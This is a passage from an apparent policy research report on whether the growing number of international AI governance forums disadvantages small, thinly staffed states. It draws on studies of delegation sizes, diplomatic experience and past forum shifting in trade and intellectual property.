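- **Personal contacts.** More forums mean more meetings among the same negotiators, and one official often covers several forums. People who meet often tend to trust one another and solve problems together. A small state's only AI officer could benefit, but only by attending often enough to belong to the group.
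- **Competition among institutions.** Institutions compete for members, money and projects. This can increase the total resources available and lets countries that receive aid choose among providers, but it also leads to duplicated work.

The main weakness in the optimistic case is that forum shifting takes staff to follow the old forum, build support in the new one and carry the result back. Alter and Raustiala say that the strategy can require extensive resources and that powerful states can use it most easily. Opportunities to shift may also be less common than the theory suggests. In Alter and Meunier's collection, the trade specialist Christina Davis doubts that states can choose among forums as often as scholars imagine.

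Neither side had much systematic evidence when Alter and Raustiala reviewed the field. They found that scholars had mapped regime complexes but had done much less to show how these affect political outcomes, and they called for more detailed case studies. They think the effect depends on the issue and on what states want.

### Whether AI needs a central body

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) applied these arguments to AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*. They define centralisation as placing the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues under a single global institution. They treat it as a matter of degree, with trade highly centralised under the World Trade Organization and environmental policy much less so.

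Cihon and colleagues count the cost of participation as a reason to centralise, since poorer governments find it hardest to spread money and staff over many bodies. In environmental policy, hundreds of sometimes overlapping agreements produced "treaty congestion", with separate travel, monitoring and reporting for each. Their AI example is less direct, because it concerns civil society groups that cannot afford to attend simultaneous meetings around the world. Most AI texts are also voluntary and require no reports, so a new AI forum probably costs a government less than a new environmental treaty.

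A single AI body would give lobbyists a single target. But powerful actors could also dominate a system of parallel bodies, because they can send people to every forum and smaller actors cannot.

Cihon and colleagues argue against a central body partly because it would probably be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Long negotiations are hard on small delegations too, so replacing ten forums with one would not necessarily save them time. A badly designed institution may also block better ones, and one that wants every major power to join may have to weaken its rules.

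Cihon and colleagues expected fragmentation to persist for the time being and suggested monitoring whether the rules of different bodies conflict, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether they fill gaps. Researchers could monitor all three without learning which countries help write the rules.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) oppose consolidation more firmly, calling it premature. They wrote for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank that receives donations from Meta and Microsoft and says that donors do not influence its findings. They argue that AI changes too fast, and raises too many different problems, for any one body to manage. Their model is the internet, where traffic takes another path when one connection fails. Similarly, several forums can try different approaches at the same time, and the others can continue if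 one stalls. They also think bureaucracy and geopolitical tensions could slow a large central body.

Kerry and colleagues' main example is the G7. Japan proposed a study of AI to the G7's digital ministers in 2016. The OECD took over the work and adopted its principles in 2019, and the G20 then drew on them. In 2023 the G7 adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and 49 governments outside the G7 later joined a group that supports it. Kerry and colleagues see this process as an efficient way to develop and spread ideas. But it leaves most small states only the choice of whether to support a finished text.

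The two papers are partly about different things. Kerry and colleagues mainly want speed and a backup in case a forum fails. Everyone benefits from a backup, but each government has to cover its own attendance, which is hardest for those with the fewest staff. Kerry and colleagues also want poorer countries to have better access, especially to technical standards bodies, but access alone does not give a country more staff.

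How much a country loses by missing a forum depends on whether governments disagree there. Alter and Meunier expect complexity to matter little where there is general consensus. There is a good deal of consensus on AI ethics. Kerry and colleagues mention a study that counted 200 sets of principles by 2023, and other research that found similar values across many such documents. A government loses very little by missing one more declaration in favour of trustworthy AI, but it could lose much more by missing a negotiation over who pays for computing power.

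A single AI body may not be a realistic alternative to many forums. Alter and Raustiala expect any new institution meant to cover a whole subject to overlap almost inevitably with existing ones. If governments created a central AI organisation without changing the work of the OECD, UNESCO and the ITU, small delegations would have one more forum to attend.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose a small state has one officer who can work on AI for 450 hours a year, about a quarter of a full-time job. Following a forum takes 120 hours a year, which covers reading its documents, attending its main meetings and reporting home. Contributing by drafting and negotiating text takes another 80, for a total of 200 hours per forum. The officer can therefore contribute to two forums, and the remaining 50 hours are not enough to follow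 a third.

The officer can contribute to two AI forums, which is half of them if there are four but only a fifth if there are ten. A large ministry with 4,500 hours needs 2,000 to contribute to all ten, and can spend the other 2,500 on research, persuading other governments or starting an eleventh forum.

However, the officer contributes to two forums in both cases, so the small state's share of the rule-making has fallen while the amount it contributes has stayed the same. The amount falls only if the forums that the officer does not follow also take up time, for example because the ministry must answer invitations or decide whether to sign a finished text. If each of these forums takes 10 hours a year, the officer can still contribute to two forums as long as there are no more than seven in total, but to only one once there are eight.

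The effect also depends on whether the new forums bring new work. If ten forums merely divide up the agenda that four used to handle, each might take 80 hours instead of 200, and the officer could contribute to five of the ten, half of them as before. But some tasks do not shrink when governments split an agenda, such as learning the procedure, travelling and getting to know the other delegates, and these reduce how much the officer can contribute.

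| Assumption | Contributes to, with four forums | Contributes to, with ten forums |
|---|---|---|
| One officer with 450 hours | 2 (half) | 2 (a fifth) |
| One officer, and each forum not followed still takes 10 hours | 2 (half) | 1 (a tenth) |
| One officer, and the ten forums only divide up the work of the four | 2 (half) | 5 (half) |
| Three like-minded states with one officer each | 4 (all) | 6 (three fifths) |
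| Five like-minded states with one officer each | 4 (all) | 10 (all) |
| A team with 4,500 hours | 4 (all) | 10 (all) |

Now suppose that the small state's proposals have a one-in-ten chance of reaching the final text in the older forums and a one-in-two chance in one of the new ones. If the officer makes one proposal in each of two older forums, the state can expect 0.2 successes a year. If the officer moves one of these proposals to the new forum, the state can expect 0.6. The state can therefore expect three times as many successes with ten forums as with four, even though it is active in a much smaller share of them.

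Three things could cancel this gain. First, the new forum's texts may carry little weight. A proposal is five times as likely to succeed there, so the gain disappears if a success there is worth less than a fifth of one in an older forum. Second, governments write more texts without the small state, which now misses eight forums instead of two. The extra 0.4 successes are cancelled if each of the six additional texts harms the state more than about a fifteenth as much as a successful proposal helps it. Third, the large ministry has 2,500 hours to spare and can follow the small state into the friendly forum. The advantage is lost if the ministry pushes the odds there back down to one in ten. Drezner's view that weaker states' gains tend to be "ephemeral" fits this last case.

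Small states can also share the work. Three like-minded states with one officer each can contribute to six of the ten forums, a larger share than one officer could manage when there were only four. But together the three states could have covered all four, and it would take five such states to cover all ten.

The officers also need time to agree on common positions, and each has only 50 hours left for this. If it takes more than that, each of the three officers can contribute to only one forum, so the group covers three. A state would then do better working alone in two forums, unless its partners' contributions serve its interests at least half as well as its own would. Groups whose members want similar things should therefore gain more from dividing up the forums than large, varied groups such as the G77.

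### Where the theories predict different things

Scholars on both sides accept that powerful states have advantages, so showing that these states usually get their way cannot settle the dispute. The table lists observations that could settle it.

| What to observe | If many forums weaken small states | If many forums help them |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves a subject to a new forum | Mostly powerful states, after weaker states have gained ground in the old forum | Weaker states too, after losing in the old forum |
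| A small state's contributions after a new forum opens, with the same staff | They fall in the older forums, and the new forum does not make up for it | They move to the new forum, and more of the state's wording reaches final texts |
| Wording that weaker states win in a friendly forum | It stays there, or powerful states undo its effect elsewhere | It later appears in the rules of the more powerful forum |
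| Bargains across subjects | They are rare outside broad bodies such as the General Assembly | Negotiators who meet in several forums trade support across them |
| Which small states gain | Mainly those with the most staff | Also poorly staffed ones that choose one forum well or share the work |

Researchers can check fairly easily who proposed a new forum, but this is weak evidence of whom it will benefit. Weaker states may start a forum that ends up serving powerful ones, and small states may gain a useful place to speak in a forum that powerful states created.

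Comparing a country's contributions before and after a new forum opens gives better evidence, provided that researchers look at all the forums together. If they looked only at UNESCO's records, a country that left UNESCO's AI work to concentrate on the Global Dialogue would seem overloaded, even if it had made a sensible choice. To tell the difference, they can check whether its proposals succeed more often in the Dialogue than they did before.

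Whether small states' gains last takes longest to find out. Drezner expects powerful states to work around those gains over time through other forums and bilateral deals. Forum shifting in Helfer's sense succeeds only if the new wording enters the main rules. Several of the AI forums date from 2023 or later, so for now the evidence on whether gains last has to come from older fields of international law.

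## Statistics on delegation size, workload and influence

Both sides of the debate over the number of forums assume that small states are short of diplomats. Staffing figures support this, although population explains only part of the shortage. Evidence is mixed on whether the shortage reduces a country's influence.

### Staff in New York and Geneva

Nauru, a Pacific island state, has one ambassador and one secretary at the UN in New York. The United States has about 200 staff there, according to Lehigh University's *The Power of Persistence*, an article about the political scientist Sabrina Arias. The UN's directory of permanent missions has one page for Nauru and ten for the United States (United Nations, 2023). The directory omits some staff and relies on what each mission reports, so it is only a rough guide to mission size.

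Small states' delegations also vary a lot in size. The same directory listed three diplomats for Andorra and 22 for Albania, which has fewer than three million people. Albania had a seat on the Security Council at the time, which probably explains much of the difference. A government can apparently find more diplomats when it has a strong enough reason, but few subjects matter as much to a foreign ministry as a Council seat.

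Much of the General Assembly's detailed work takes place in six committees, which deal with disarmament, economics, social and humanitarian questions, decolonisation, budgets and law. Nauru's ambassador has to follow all six or skip some. Angola, a much larger country, listed different diplomats for four of them. Some countries' UN ambassadors are also their ambassadors to the United States.

Small island states have less representation in Geneva than in New York. All of them have a mission in New York, some of the poorest with help from subsidised offices that the Commonwealth Secretariat has offered since the early 1980s, according to The Round Table's *Climate change and the active participation of small states in international organisations*. But more than a third of the 39 small island developing states had no mission in Geneva in 2023, according to Swissinfo's *Small island states punch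 above their weight at UN Human Rights Council*. For ITU meetings on AI and the Global Dialogue's Geneva sessions, a government without a mission in the city has to fly someone in, borrow a diplomat from another post or miss the meeting.

Small states with a mission in Geneva are still stretched. The Marshall Islands' ambassador arrived there in 2019 with no office, bank account or staff, and four years later had one other diplomat, an assistant and a couple of interns. The Maldives had five diplomats, who dealt with the UN organisations in Geneva as well as Switzerland, Austria, Italy, Morocco and Turkey. The UN Human Rights Council alone meets three times a year, usually for four or five weeks each time. One session in 2023 ran into a sixth week and considered 43 resolutions. Newer subjects, including AI, have lengthened the sessions.

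The Maldives' ambassador told Swissinfo that a mission must choose its priorities or it will be unable to do substantive work on anything. Setting priorities can succeed, as in 2021, when the Marshall Islands led the Council's resolution to appoint an independent expert on climate change.

### Why some delegations are larger than others

In *How Many at the Table?*, Vlček counted the delegates that governments registered for plenary meetings of 17 international organisations between 2014 and 2018. A plenary is the meeting of all members that takes an organisation's main decisions. The average delegation had about eight people, but at least half had four or fewer. Averages were higher in the organisations that matter most for AI: about 14 at UNESCO, 13 at the General Assembly and 12 at the ITU. South Korea registered the largest delegation, 221 people, for an ITU conference it hosted. Most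 of the smallest delegations came from small island states.

Vlček then used a regression to estimate how much each of several factors changes expected delegation size when the others stay at their average, and found that four had a clear effect.

| Factor | At one extreme | Predicted delegates | At the other extreme | Predicted delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | Tuvalu, Nauru, Kiribati | 2 | United States | 17 |
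| Years of membership | Newest members | 4 | Founding members of the ITU | 15 |
| Interest in the organisation | Least interested | 2 | Most interested | 23 |
| Regional organisations joined | None | 7 | Eleven | 4 |

These estimates imply that a country with an economy ten times as large sends about 50% more delegates. Vlček measured the economy by total GDP, which is low for a poor country but also for a rich and tiny one, so this result does not separate the effect of being small from the effect of being poor. The measure of a country's interest in an organisation is even weaker. Vlček counted English-language news articles that mentioned both, and big countries appear in more articles regardless of their interest in the organisation.

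The last row of the table fits the idea that states save staff by letting regional partners speak for them. The effect is modest, about 4% fewer delegates for each additional regional organisation.

Some small states send large delegations to the UN General Assembly. Vlček (2023), in *Who cares about the UN General Assembly?*, examined delegations from 1993 to 2016 and found that they grew considerably. The UN Charter allows each member five representatives, but the Assembly's rules add five alternates and any number of advisers. The United States and Russia generally sent the most people, but Finland, Norway and Switzerland also sent big delegations, as did Nigeria and Bangladesh. Wealth cannot explain the size of the Nigerian and Bangladeshi delegations. Vlček found that governments also send more people when they care about subjects such as human rights, security or economic development.

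Researchers have studied delegations most closely at climate talks. Kaya and Steuer Schofield (2020), in *Which Countries Send More Delegates to Climate Change Conferences?*, analysed every country's delegations to the annual UN climate conferences from 1995 to 2015. In Paris in 2015, Trinidad and Tobago had three delegates and Canada had 287. Richer countries sent more people, but only up to a point. Delegations shrank by about 3% for every additional thousand miles between a country's capital and the conference. At that rate, a country as far from the venue as the Marshall Islands are from Geneva would send about a fifth fewer delegates than a similar country near the venue.

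Kaya and Steuer Schofield also found that oil exporters and countries with high carbon emissions per person sent larger delegations, but found little evidence that vulnerable countries did. They think industries that stand to lose from emission cuts press their governments for a bigger presence. AI companies may similarly press their governments to attend AI forums, while governments whose citizens mostly use foreign systems may not face that pressure.

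The size of a delegation can be a poor guide to how many of its members negotiate. Guinea registered 398 people for the Paris climate conference and Côte d'Ivoire 338, but each sent two to the technical session that followed, according to a count cited in *Compensating for small delegation size in environmental negotiations* (Klöck and Castro, 2022). Many people on the lists for the big conferences handle security, the press or protocol and never negotiate.

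Klöck and Castro therefore looked at who the delegates were. They took the participant lists of 54 climate meetings between 1995 and 2019 and followed named individuals from 112 countries with at most 11 million people. Government delegations from these countries averaged 12 people at the annual conferences and four at the technical sessions. Klöck and Castro examined three ways in which a small delegation might make up for its size:

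- adding outside experts from NGOs, think tanks or consultancies
- sending people who have attended many earlier meetings
- sending the same team each time, so that its members can specialise

Two island states, Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands, spent heavily to send the same negotiators and support staff to every session. Participant lists can show whether countries keep their teams together, but to find out whether this works, researchers would have to compare the countries' proposals with the final texts.

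In *Who sits at the table?*, Tarlea, Castro and Michaelowa extended this approach to 58 meetings and also measured the share of government officials and the size of the supporting entourage. They too argue that headcount alone is a poor measure of a country's capacity.

In *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations*, Klöck, Baatz and Wendler (2025) put the minimum delegation size for a climate conference at around 15, which allows delegates to cover all the relevant meetings and some side events, talk to the press and get some sleep. In a survey, negotiators from small island states had suggested fewer, mostly between four and ten, while observers had seen delegations of about 17 struggle. Klöck and colleagues admit that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

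Between 2015 and 2023, 31 parties to the climate convention averaged fewer than 15 delegates, and 105, more than half of all parties, had 15 or fewer at least once. About 30 countries are therefore chronically short of delegates, while more than 70 others are short occasionally. Shortages had eased by the 2023 conference in Dubai, where 16 countries sent 15 or fewer delegates, compared with around 70 at each conference from 2016 to 2019. Most governments seem able to send more people when a subject becomes important enough, although some of the growth is in delegates who do not negotiate.

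### How much work the meetings create

In *Measuring the Negotiation Burden of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Muñoz, Thrasher and Najam (2009) counted the meetings of ten leading environmental treaties between 1992 and 2007. The most important meetings alone took up 1,626 days, according to Boston University's Pardee Center, where the three worked. The load levelled off at about 115 meeting days and 185 decisions a year. A diplomat who attended everything would spend about half of each working year in meetings, not counting travel or preparation. The budgets of the treaties' secretariats grew ninefold over the period, from about $8 million to $76 million.

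*There are currently over 500 Multilateral Environment Agreements* (2012), by the campaign group ETC Group, gives a larger total for a larger set of treaties. It reports that 18 major agreements held 540 meetings and took 5,084 decisions in the 15 years to 2007, or about 340 decisions a year. Per agreement, the two counts are nearly the same, at about 19 decisions a year.

This similarity suggests that the workload grows roughly in proportion to the number of treaties, as it would if each new treaty added work instead of taking over some of the existing work. But two averages are weak evidence, and neither count shows how the workload of existing treaties changed when governments signed a new one. AI forums also produce far fewer decisions than environmental treaties, so the treaties are a poor guide to how much time the forums take.

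Work can also grow inside a single forum. The General Assembly's agenda grew from 120 items and sub-items in 1946 to 335 in 2016, according to Vlček. By 2023 members were concerned enough to ask the Secretariat for a history of the agenda to help them decide which items to take up less often, merge or drop. The United Nations published it as *Evolution of the agenda of the General Assembly* (2024).

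Counts of days and decisions leave out clashes between meetings. The climate conferences formally allow only two meetings at a time, but the limit does not cover informal consultations. At the 2014 conference, one researcher counted at least 17 meetings at once, according to Klöck and Castro. Talks also run late, and a delegation of two cannot work in shifts. The final session of the 2019 conference ended more than 40 hours behind schedule, according to Klöck and colleagues.

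All of this happened inside one forum, so merging AI forums would not end clashes if the merged forum ran a dozen working groups at the same time.

### Panke on the General Assembly

The political scientist Diana Panke found that small states participate less in the UN General Assembly than larger ones. She called the tension there between formal equality and real inequality "immense", according to the University of Freiburg's research magazine, uni'wissen (2013). São Tomé and Príncipe has the same vote as China but far fewer people to negotiate a text beforehand.

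Panke gave three reasons for the gap. A large mission can work on many subjects at once and build a wide network, which a single delegate cannot. Countries such as Britain and France have budgets thousands of times larger than Kiribati's. Their foreign ministries also do much of the preparation and call in experts when their diplomats need them. Panke's later research, which Vlček cites, found that countries with a high GDP speak more often in negotiations, and that countries with few staff and little money often do not vote.

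This is good evidence that staff and money affect participation, but weaker evidence that they affect influence, because a country may speak often and change nothing. Silence also has other causes, since governments sometimes skip a vote to avoid offending a powerful partner, which looks the same in the records as having nobody to send.

Panke thinks small states can still have influence. They can act faster and more flexibly than large countries. Small groups of states have too few votes to rely on, so they have to win others over with arguments, and Panke found that they can if they work together closely.

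Panke also drew conditions for success from cases in the EU, UN conferences, the talks on the International Criminal Court and trade disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Small states tend to do best when:

- the forum has established procedures, and either each state has one vote or all must agree
- they concentrate on their most important issues
- they build up their own knowledge of the subject
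- they chair meetings and help set the agenda
- they start persuading others early, alone or with allies

A small state can follow most of this advice by itself, but it cannot choose a forum's voting rules. The General Assembly's rules meet one of the conditions that Panke considers important. In the G7 or an AI summit, an outsider has no vote or veto over the text. If governments moved an AI subject from the Assembly to such a forum, small states would lose that condition, even if their diplomats were no busier.

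The advice to concentrate suggests that a small state may lose little from a new forum it can ignore. But Panke's cases mainly explain how small states succeed, so they cannot show how often this happens.

### Arias on experienced ambassadors

Sabrina Arias (2023) reaches a more hopeful conclusion in *Who Sets the Agenda?*, where she argues that small states have most influence early on, when governments propose subjects and build coalitions. Few people watch these stages, so powerful states find it harder to use their money or military strength there. Final votes are public, so a large state can easily see who opposed it and respond. Arias thinks earlier researchers overestimated the influence of powerful states because they focused on these votes.

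In this account, small states instead have "diplomatic capital", influence that a diplomat gains through experience. Experienced diplomats know more people, understand the issues better and have mastered the rules. From interviews with diplomats from nearly 50 countries' missions, Arias concluded that personal networks matter most. But fewer diplomats know the rules than one might expect, and several of those interviewed did not know how to propose an agenda item.

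To measure experience, Arias recorded every ambassador and deputy listed in the UN's annual directories of missions from 1946 to 2018, a total of 21,159 entries. Arias compiled them by hand because the directories' format and spelling of names changed from year to year.

Small states kept their ambassadors in New York longer on average. Diplomats from countries such as Germany and the United States usually move on after two to four years, according to Lehigh University, while Liechtenstein's ambassador has served for more than 20. Large foreign services rotate people to maintain morale and recruitment and bring in fresh views. A small ministry often has nobody to send as a replacement, so being short of staff can have the accidental benefit of more experienced diplomats.

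Arias compared these records with 1,476 agenda items states proposed over the same years and 8,899 side meetings they held between 2003 and 2017. States with more experienced ambassadors proposed more items and hosted more side meetings, and they did less of both when a novice took over. Arias also compared the topics with governments' annual speeches to the Assembly and found that those raised at these early stages matched small states' stated priorities better than those raised at later stages.

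Experience seems to help only up to a point. Diplomats were most effective after five to eight years in the post, and then their performance declined.

A government's interest in the UN may affect both how long it keeps a good ambassador in place and how many items it proposes. Arias therefore looked at ambassadors who died in office, since their deaths had nothing to do with that interest. Countries proposed less after these deaths, and the drop probably came from losing the person. This is the strongest evidence in any of these studies that an individual diplomat affects what a country contributes.

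It is not entirely clear why activity fell after the deaths. When the ambassador in a mission of two dies, the country loses its most experienced diplomat and half the mission's staff, and the post may stay empty for months. The fall could reflect the vacancy as much as the lost experience. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a substitute could fill the vacancy within weeks but could not quickly rebuild 15 years of contacts.

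Arias repeated part of the analysis for trade, using diplomats' length of service from 1983 to 2009 and WTO agenda items from 1995 to 2009, and found that experience played a similar role. The result is therefore less likely to depend on some peculiarity of the General Assembly. But a state can propose an agenda item without changing any trade rule. *Manoeuvring at the Margins* attributes small states' weak voice in trade talks to their small markets, which leave them with little to offer. Both findings can be true, since experience may help a state start a discussion whose outcome then depends on market power.

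Arias's figures leave out amendments made during line-by-line negotiation and the work of small states as chairs. Namibia, for example, with about 2.5 million people, co-led the negotiations on the Pact for the Future in 2024, as Lupel and colleagues note. Arias's total averages about 20 agenda items a year for the whole membership, so most countries propose none in most years.

Panke and Arias disagree less than they seem to, because Panke studied participation across the Assembly's whole process, where larger delegations have an advantage, while Arias looked mainly at the early steps, which a single well-connected person can take. A small delegation could be good at introducing a subject and still lose control of the text once negotiations begin.

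### What happens when governments add a forum

Most of these researchers examined one forum at a time, and none directly tested what happens to small delegations when governments add another. In the closest tests, Vlček found that belonging to more international organisations had no significant effect on the size of the delegation a country sent to each plenary, and Kaya and Steuer Schofield found that the number of organisations a country had joined made no difference to its climate delegations.

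These results are weak evidence against the idea that many forums overload small states. Plenaries take place at most once a year, and Vlček points out that they seldom overlap. Overload is more likely to appear in the consultations and working groups between plenaries. A government may also keep sending two people to every meeting while those two have less and less time to prepare. The number of memberships is also a poor guide to the number of forums on one subject, since a country can join many organisations of which only one works on AI.

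Arias's records could support a better test, because they cover individual countries year by year for seven decades. A researcher could check whether small states proposed fewer agenda items in New York after annual climate conferences began in 1995, compared with large states and with their own earlier record. This comparison would not show whether small states contributed more in the climate talks than they gave up in the Assembly.

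None of these researchers measured whether the experience that helps small states in one forum also helps them in another. The WTO result shows that long service in trade diplomacy helps in trade diplomacy, but not that long service in New York helps in Geneva. The rest of this section is inference from the three things that Arias thinks experience provides.

Knowledge of the subject should transfer best between forums. An official who understands how governments test AI systems can use that knowledge at UNESCO, the OECD or a summit. Knowledge of procedure transfers only between forums that work in similar ways. An ambassador who knows the General Assembly well should have little trouble with the consultations on the Global Dialogue, which the Assembly created, but would have to learn from scratch how the ITU's study groups work.

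Personal networks, which Arias considers the most important, probably transfer worst between forums because they depend on meeting the same people repeatedly. *Proximity Matters* (Arias and Bare, 2025) uses the Assembly's random seating plan to investigate whether diplomats who sit near each other are more likely to collaborate. Networks built this way should help at Global Dialogue sessions in New York, which many of the same diplomats will attend. They should help much less at UNESCO in Paris, or in technical standards committees, where the other participants are mostly engineers.

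Governments seem to think that diplomatic skill transfers between forums. Some bring talented diplomats from their New York missions into the climate talks, according to work that Klöck and Castro cite. But when a two-person mission lends its ambassador to another forum for two weeks, it has to do without its best negotiator in New York.

If this reasoning is right, a new forum takes up small states' staff time and also reduces the advantage they get from long-serving ambassadors, one of the few they have over large missions. Everyone in a new forum starts with few contacts and little knowledge of the procedure. Large states lose less because they rotate their diplomats every few years anyway and rely on having more staff. The effect should be weakest for forums attached to the General Assembly and strongest for those that meet elsewhere and deal with other ministries.

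Delegates may also need years in a new forum before their experience of it is most useful. If Arias's peak of five to eight years' experience applied to a single forum, no delegate would reach it in the Global Dialogue before 2031, and governments may have closed the Dialogue by then.

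## Past cases where changing forums favoured well-resourced states

If diplomatic experience transfers poorly between forums, moving a subject to a new forum should favour governments with many specialists. Governments have moved negotiations on intellectual property, trade and corporate tax between forums. The states that gained usually also had large markets, so the outcomes alone do not show whether small states lost because they had too few staff or because they had little to bargain with.

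### Intellectual property: from WIPO to TRIPS

Until the 1980s, governments discussed patents and copyright mainly at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency where each member has one vote. WIPO's main patent treaty, the Paris Convention, let each country decide how long patents lasted and which inventions they covered, and about fifty countries granted no patents on medicines. In conference talks between 1980 and 1984, developing countries, by then a majority, tried to revise the convention so that governments could more easily let local firms use foreign patents without the owner's consent. The United States objected, and the conference ended without agreement on a revised text.

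The United States then took the subject to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO. GATT members could punish rule-breaking with tariffs, which WIPO could not do. Sell (2003), in *Private Power, Public Law*, traces the move to about a dozen American companies, including Pfizer, IBM and Merck. They formed a committee in 1986, lobbied the US government and won over business federations in Europe and Japan. Braithwaite and Drahos (2000), in *Global Business Regulation*, treat the episode as a leading example of forum shifting and argue that only powerful, well-resourced actors can use the strategy.

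The three business groups published a model text in 1988. Two years later, negotiators had drafts from the European Community, the United States, Japan, Switzerland and a group of 14 developing countries. Switzerland had fewer than seven million people, but it had large drug companies and plenty of patent lawyers. A Swedish ambassador chaired the talks and combined the drafts. Small, rich countries could therefore take a leading part. Uruguay was the only member of the developing-country group with far fewer than ten million people.

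The result was the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which took effect in 1995. It requires patents of at least 20 years in every field of technology, and governments can enforce it through the WTO's dispute system. Countries had to accept TRIPS to join the WTO. Sell reports that the companies' adviser thought the companies had obtained 95% of what they wanted.

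Few small states had a drug industry, so TRIPS hurt them mostly indirectly. It obliged larger countries such as India, which supplied cheap copies of patented medicines, to start granting patents on medicines. Governments later used health and plant forums to recover some of what they had lost.

Developing countries expected better access for their farm goods and textiles in return, but small states did not all want the same concessions. Mauritius had privileged access to rich countries' clothing markets and lost much of that advantage when textile quotas ended in 2005. According to *Manoeuvring at the Margins*, employment in its textile and clothing industry fell from 77,000 in 2001 to about 55,000 in 2007.

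### Stricter terms in bilateral treaties

After 1995, the United States sought stricter intellectual property terms country by country. It signed trade agreements with Jordan in 2000, Chile and Singapore in 2003, and five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic in 2004. The agreements typically stop rival manufacturers from relying on a drug company's test data for at least five years, and they lengthen patents to make up for slow approvals. In 2002 Congress told American negotiators to seek protection similar to that in US law, so the United States usually came to negotiations with its text largely written.

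Under TRIPS, a WTO member that grants stronger intellectual property protection to one country's companies generally has to grant it to those of every other member, with no general exception for trade agreements. A small state that accepted longer patents in a deal with the United States therefore could not use the same concession to bargain with the EU later.

Staff shortages affected some of these bilateral talks. When the EU negotiated trade agreements with African, Caribbean and Pacific countries in the 2000s, nine of the 18 representatives in Brussels interviewed for *Manoeuvring at the Margins* relied on the EU as a primary source of information about the agreements. A delegation that gets its facts from the other side will struggle to find weak points in that side's proposal.

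Some Caribbean negotiators nevertheless preferred bilateral talks, where partners could tailor terms to a small country's needs, to multilateral talks, where its concerns might be overlooked. Their governments chose to negotiate with the EU before negotiating with Canada and the United States because they expected the EU to be more flexible, but it was less flexible than they had hoped.

### How much the number of forums mattered for patents

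A second forum mattered a great deal in the TRIPS case because the United States could turn to the trade talks after WIPO. But there is little evidence that small delegations lost because they were too busy with WIPO to attend those talks. Brazil and India had capable negotiators and led the opposition, yet they too gave way. In 1988 the United States put tariffs on some Brazilian goods because Brazil did not grant patents on medicines, and it threatened other countries with similar measures.

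The trade round also let states exchange concessions across subjects, which mainly helped the states with the most to offer and withhold. Benvenisti and Downs think such exchanges help weak states, but a broad forum probably protects small states only when they can trade votes, and votes counted for little in GATT.

African governments also lost out in this trade round because they lacked staff. Frempong (2003), in *Capacity Building for WTO Participation*, describes them as short of experience and of expertise in economics and trade law. Many had already opened their markets under programmes agreed with international lenders, but they failed to claim credit for this in the talks. Some Latin American countries got credit for promising to cap their tariffs, which African governments seldom did. Better-staffed delegations might have won something in return for their earlier reforms, though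 they would probably still have had to accept TRIPS.

### Trade: one organisation with many meetings

The same trade round replaced GATT, which had dealt mainly with trade in goods, with the WTO. The United States, the European Community and Japan wanted binding rules on other subjects too, such as services. The WTO opened in 1995 with a large set of agreements, most of which had their own council or committee. Although one organisation now handled many subjects, a mission still had to cover each of them.

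At a conference in Singapore in 1996, ministers added more subjects to the work programme, including investment and competition policy. A book from the Commonwealth Secretariat reports that a number of ambassadors and officials in Geneva lacked expertise in most of the new subjects. The briefs they got from home were sometimes cursory because officials there lacked it too.

WTO members draft the rules themselves, usually from a proposal by one government or a coalition. They often settle the hardest points in "green room" meetings, to which the director-general or a chair invites a limited number of delegations. Mauritius was one of the few small countries invited, because it chaired various groups.

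Many poorer WTO members had nobody in Geneva to take part. *Options for Improving Africa's Participation in the WTO* (Blackhurst, Lyakurwa and Oyejide, 2000) looked for remedies. Fifteen of the 37 African countries whose staff Frempong listed as of August 2001 had no resident delegate, and four had one. The 37 countries had 63 people in total, while the WTO held about fifty meetings and consultations a week. These figures overstate the staff available, because most delegates also covered other organisations. In five of the missions that answered questions about workload, the two or three listed officials together did the WTO work of between 0.75 and 2.1 full-time staff.

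Population was a poor guide to staffing here too. Mauritius, with 1.1 million people, had five representatives, while Kenya had three and Mozambique, with nearly 19 million people, had none.

*Manoeuvring at the Margins* reports similar findings for countries with about 1.5 million people or fewer. Of the 30 WTO members and observers without a Geneva mission in 2006, 20 were small states. In a 2008 survey, 43 of 62 respondents said their country had at most two people working full time on trade negotiations in Geneva, including 17 who said it had none. The survey's response rate was only about 22%, so the general pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

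In 2007 the WTO reviewed the trade policies of six eastern Caribbean members together. Three sent no minister, so St Lucia's trade minister made five presentations in one day: one for the region, one for St Lucia and one for each of those three. At the 2003 WTO conference in Cancún, two or three African negotiators on cotton faced several hundred Americans.

### What has changed at the WTO

African countries have since opened many more missions in Geneva. According to Apecu's *The Level of African Engagement at the World Trade Organization*, the share of African members with a mission there rose from half in 1995 to 80% in 2005 and almost 93% in 2010. The average number of staff covering the WTO rose only from three to four. In 2009 there were 147 meetings a week, roughly three times Frempong's figure for the start of the decade, though the two figures may not cover the same things.

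Some WTO members still have no mission in Geneva. Nearly 20 people from ten countries attended the WTO's 2024 course for these members, according to Freight & Trade Alliance's *Geneva Week invites participants to delve into recent developments in international trade* (2024). There are probably more than ten such members, since that figure counts only those that attended. The WTO is also giving less help, training 31% fewer officials in 2025 than in 2024, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Report Highlights Strong Technical Assistance Delivery Despite Funding Constraints in 2025* (2026).

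The extra offices did not lead to a matching rise in contributions. African countries made up about 27% of the World Trade Organization's members, but between 1995 and 2010 they held 78 of 529 chairs of regular committees, or 15%. In the Doha Round of trade talks, which began in 2001, they had held six of 99 chairs of negotiating groups by 2010. They also submitted fewer proposals on agriculture than any other region except the Middle East, although farming was a declared priority.

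Apecu attributes African countries' limited participation in the WTO mainly to a habit of asking for exemptions instead of shaping the rules, poor coordination with capitals, the way members assign their negotiators and a small share of world trade. Apecu gives less weight to a lack of specialised skills. WTO training activities for African countries rose from 324 in 2000 to 1,513 in 2010 without a matching rise in participation. Training helps only if governments send the right people and keep them in relevant jobs. Frempong reports that in 2001 Togo sent a customs officer to the WTO's trade policy course and Benin sent a tax officer, neither of whom had much to do with trade policy at home.

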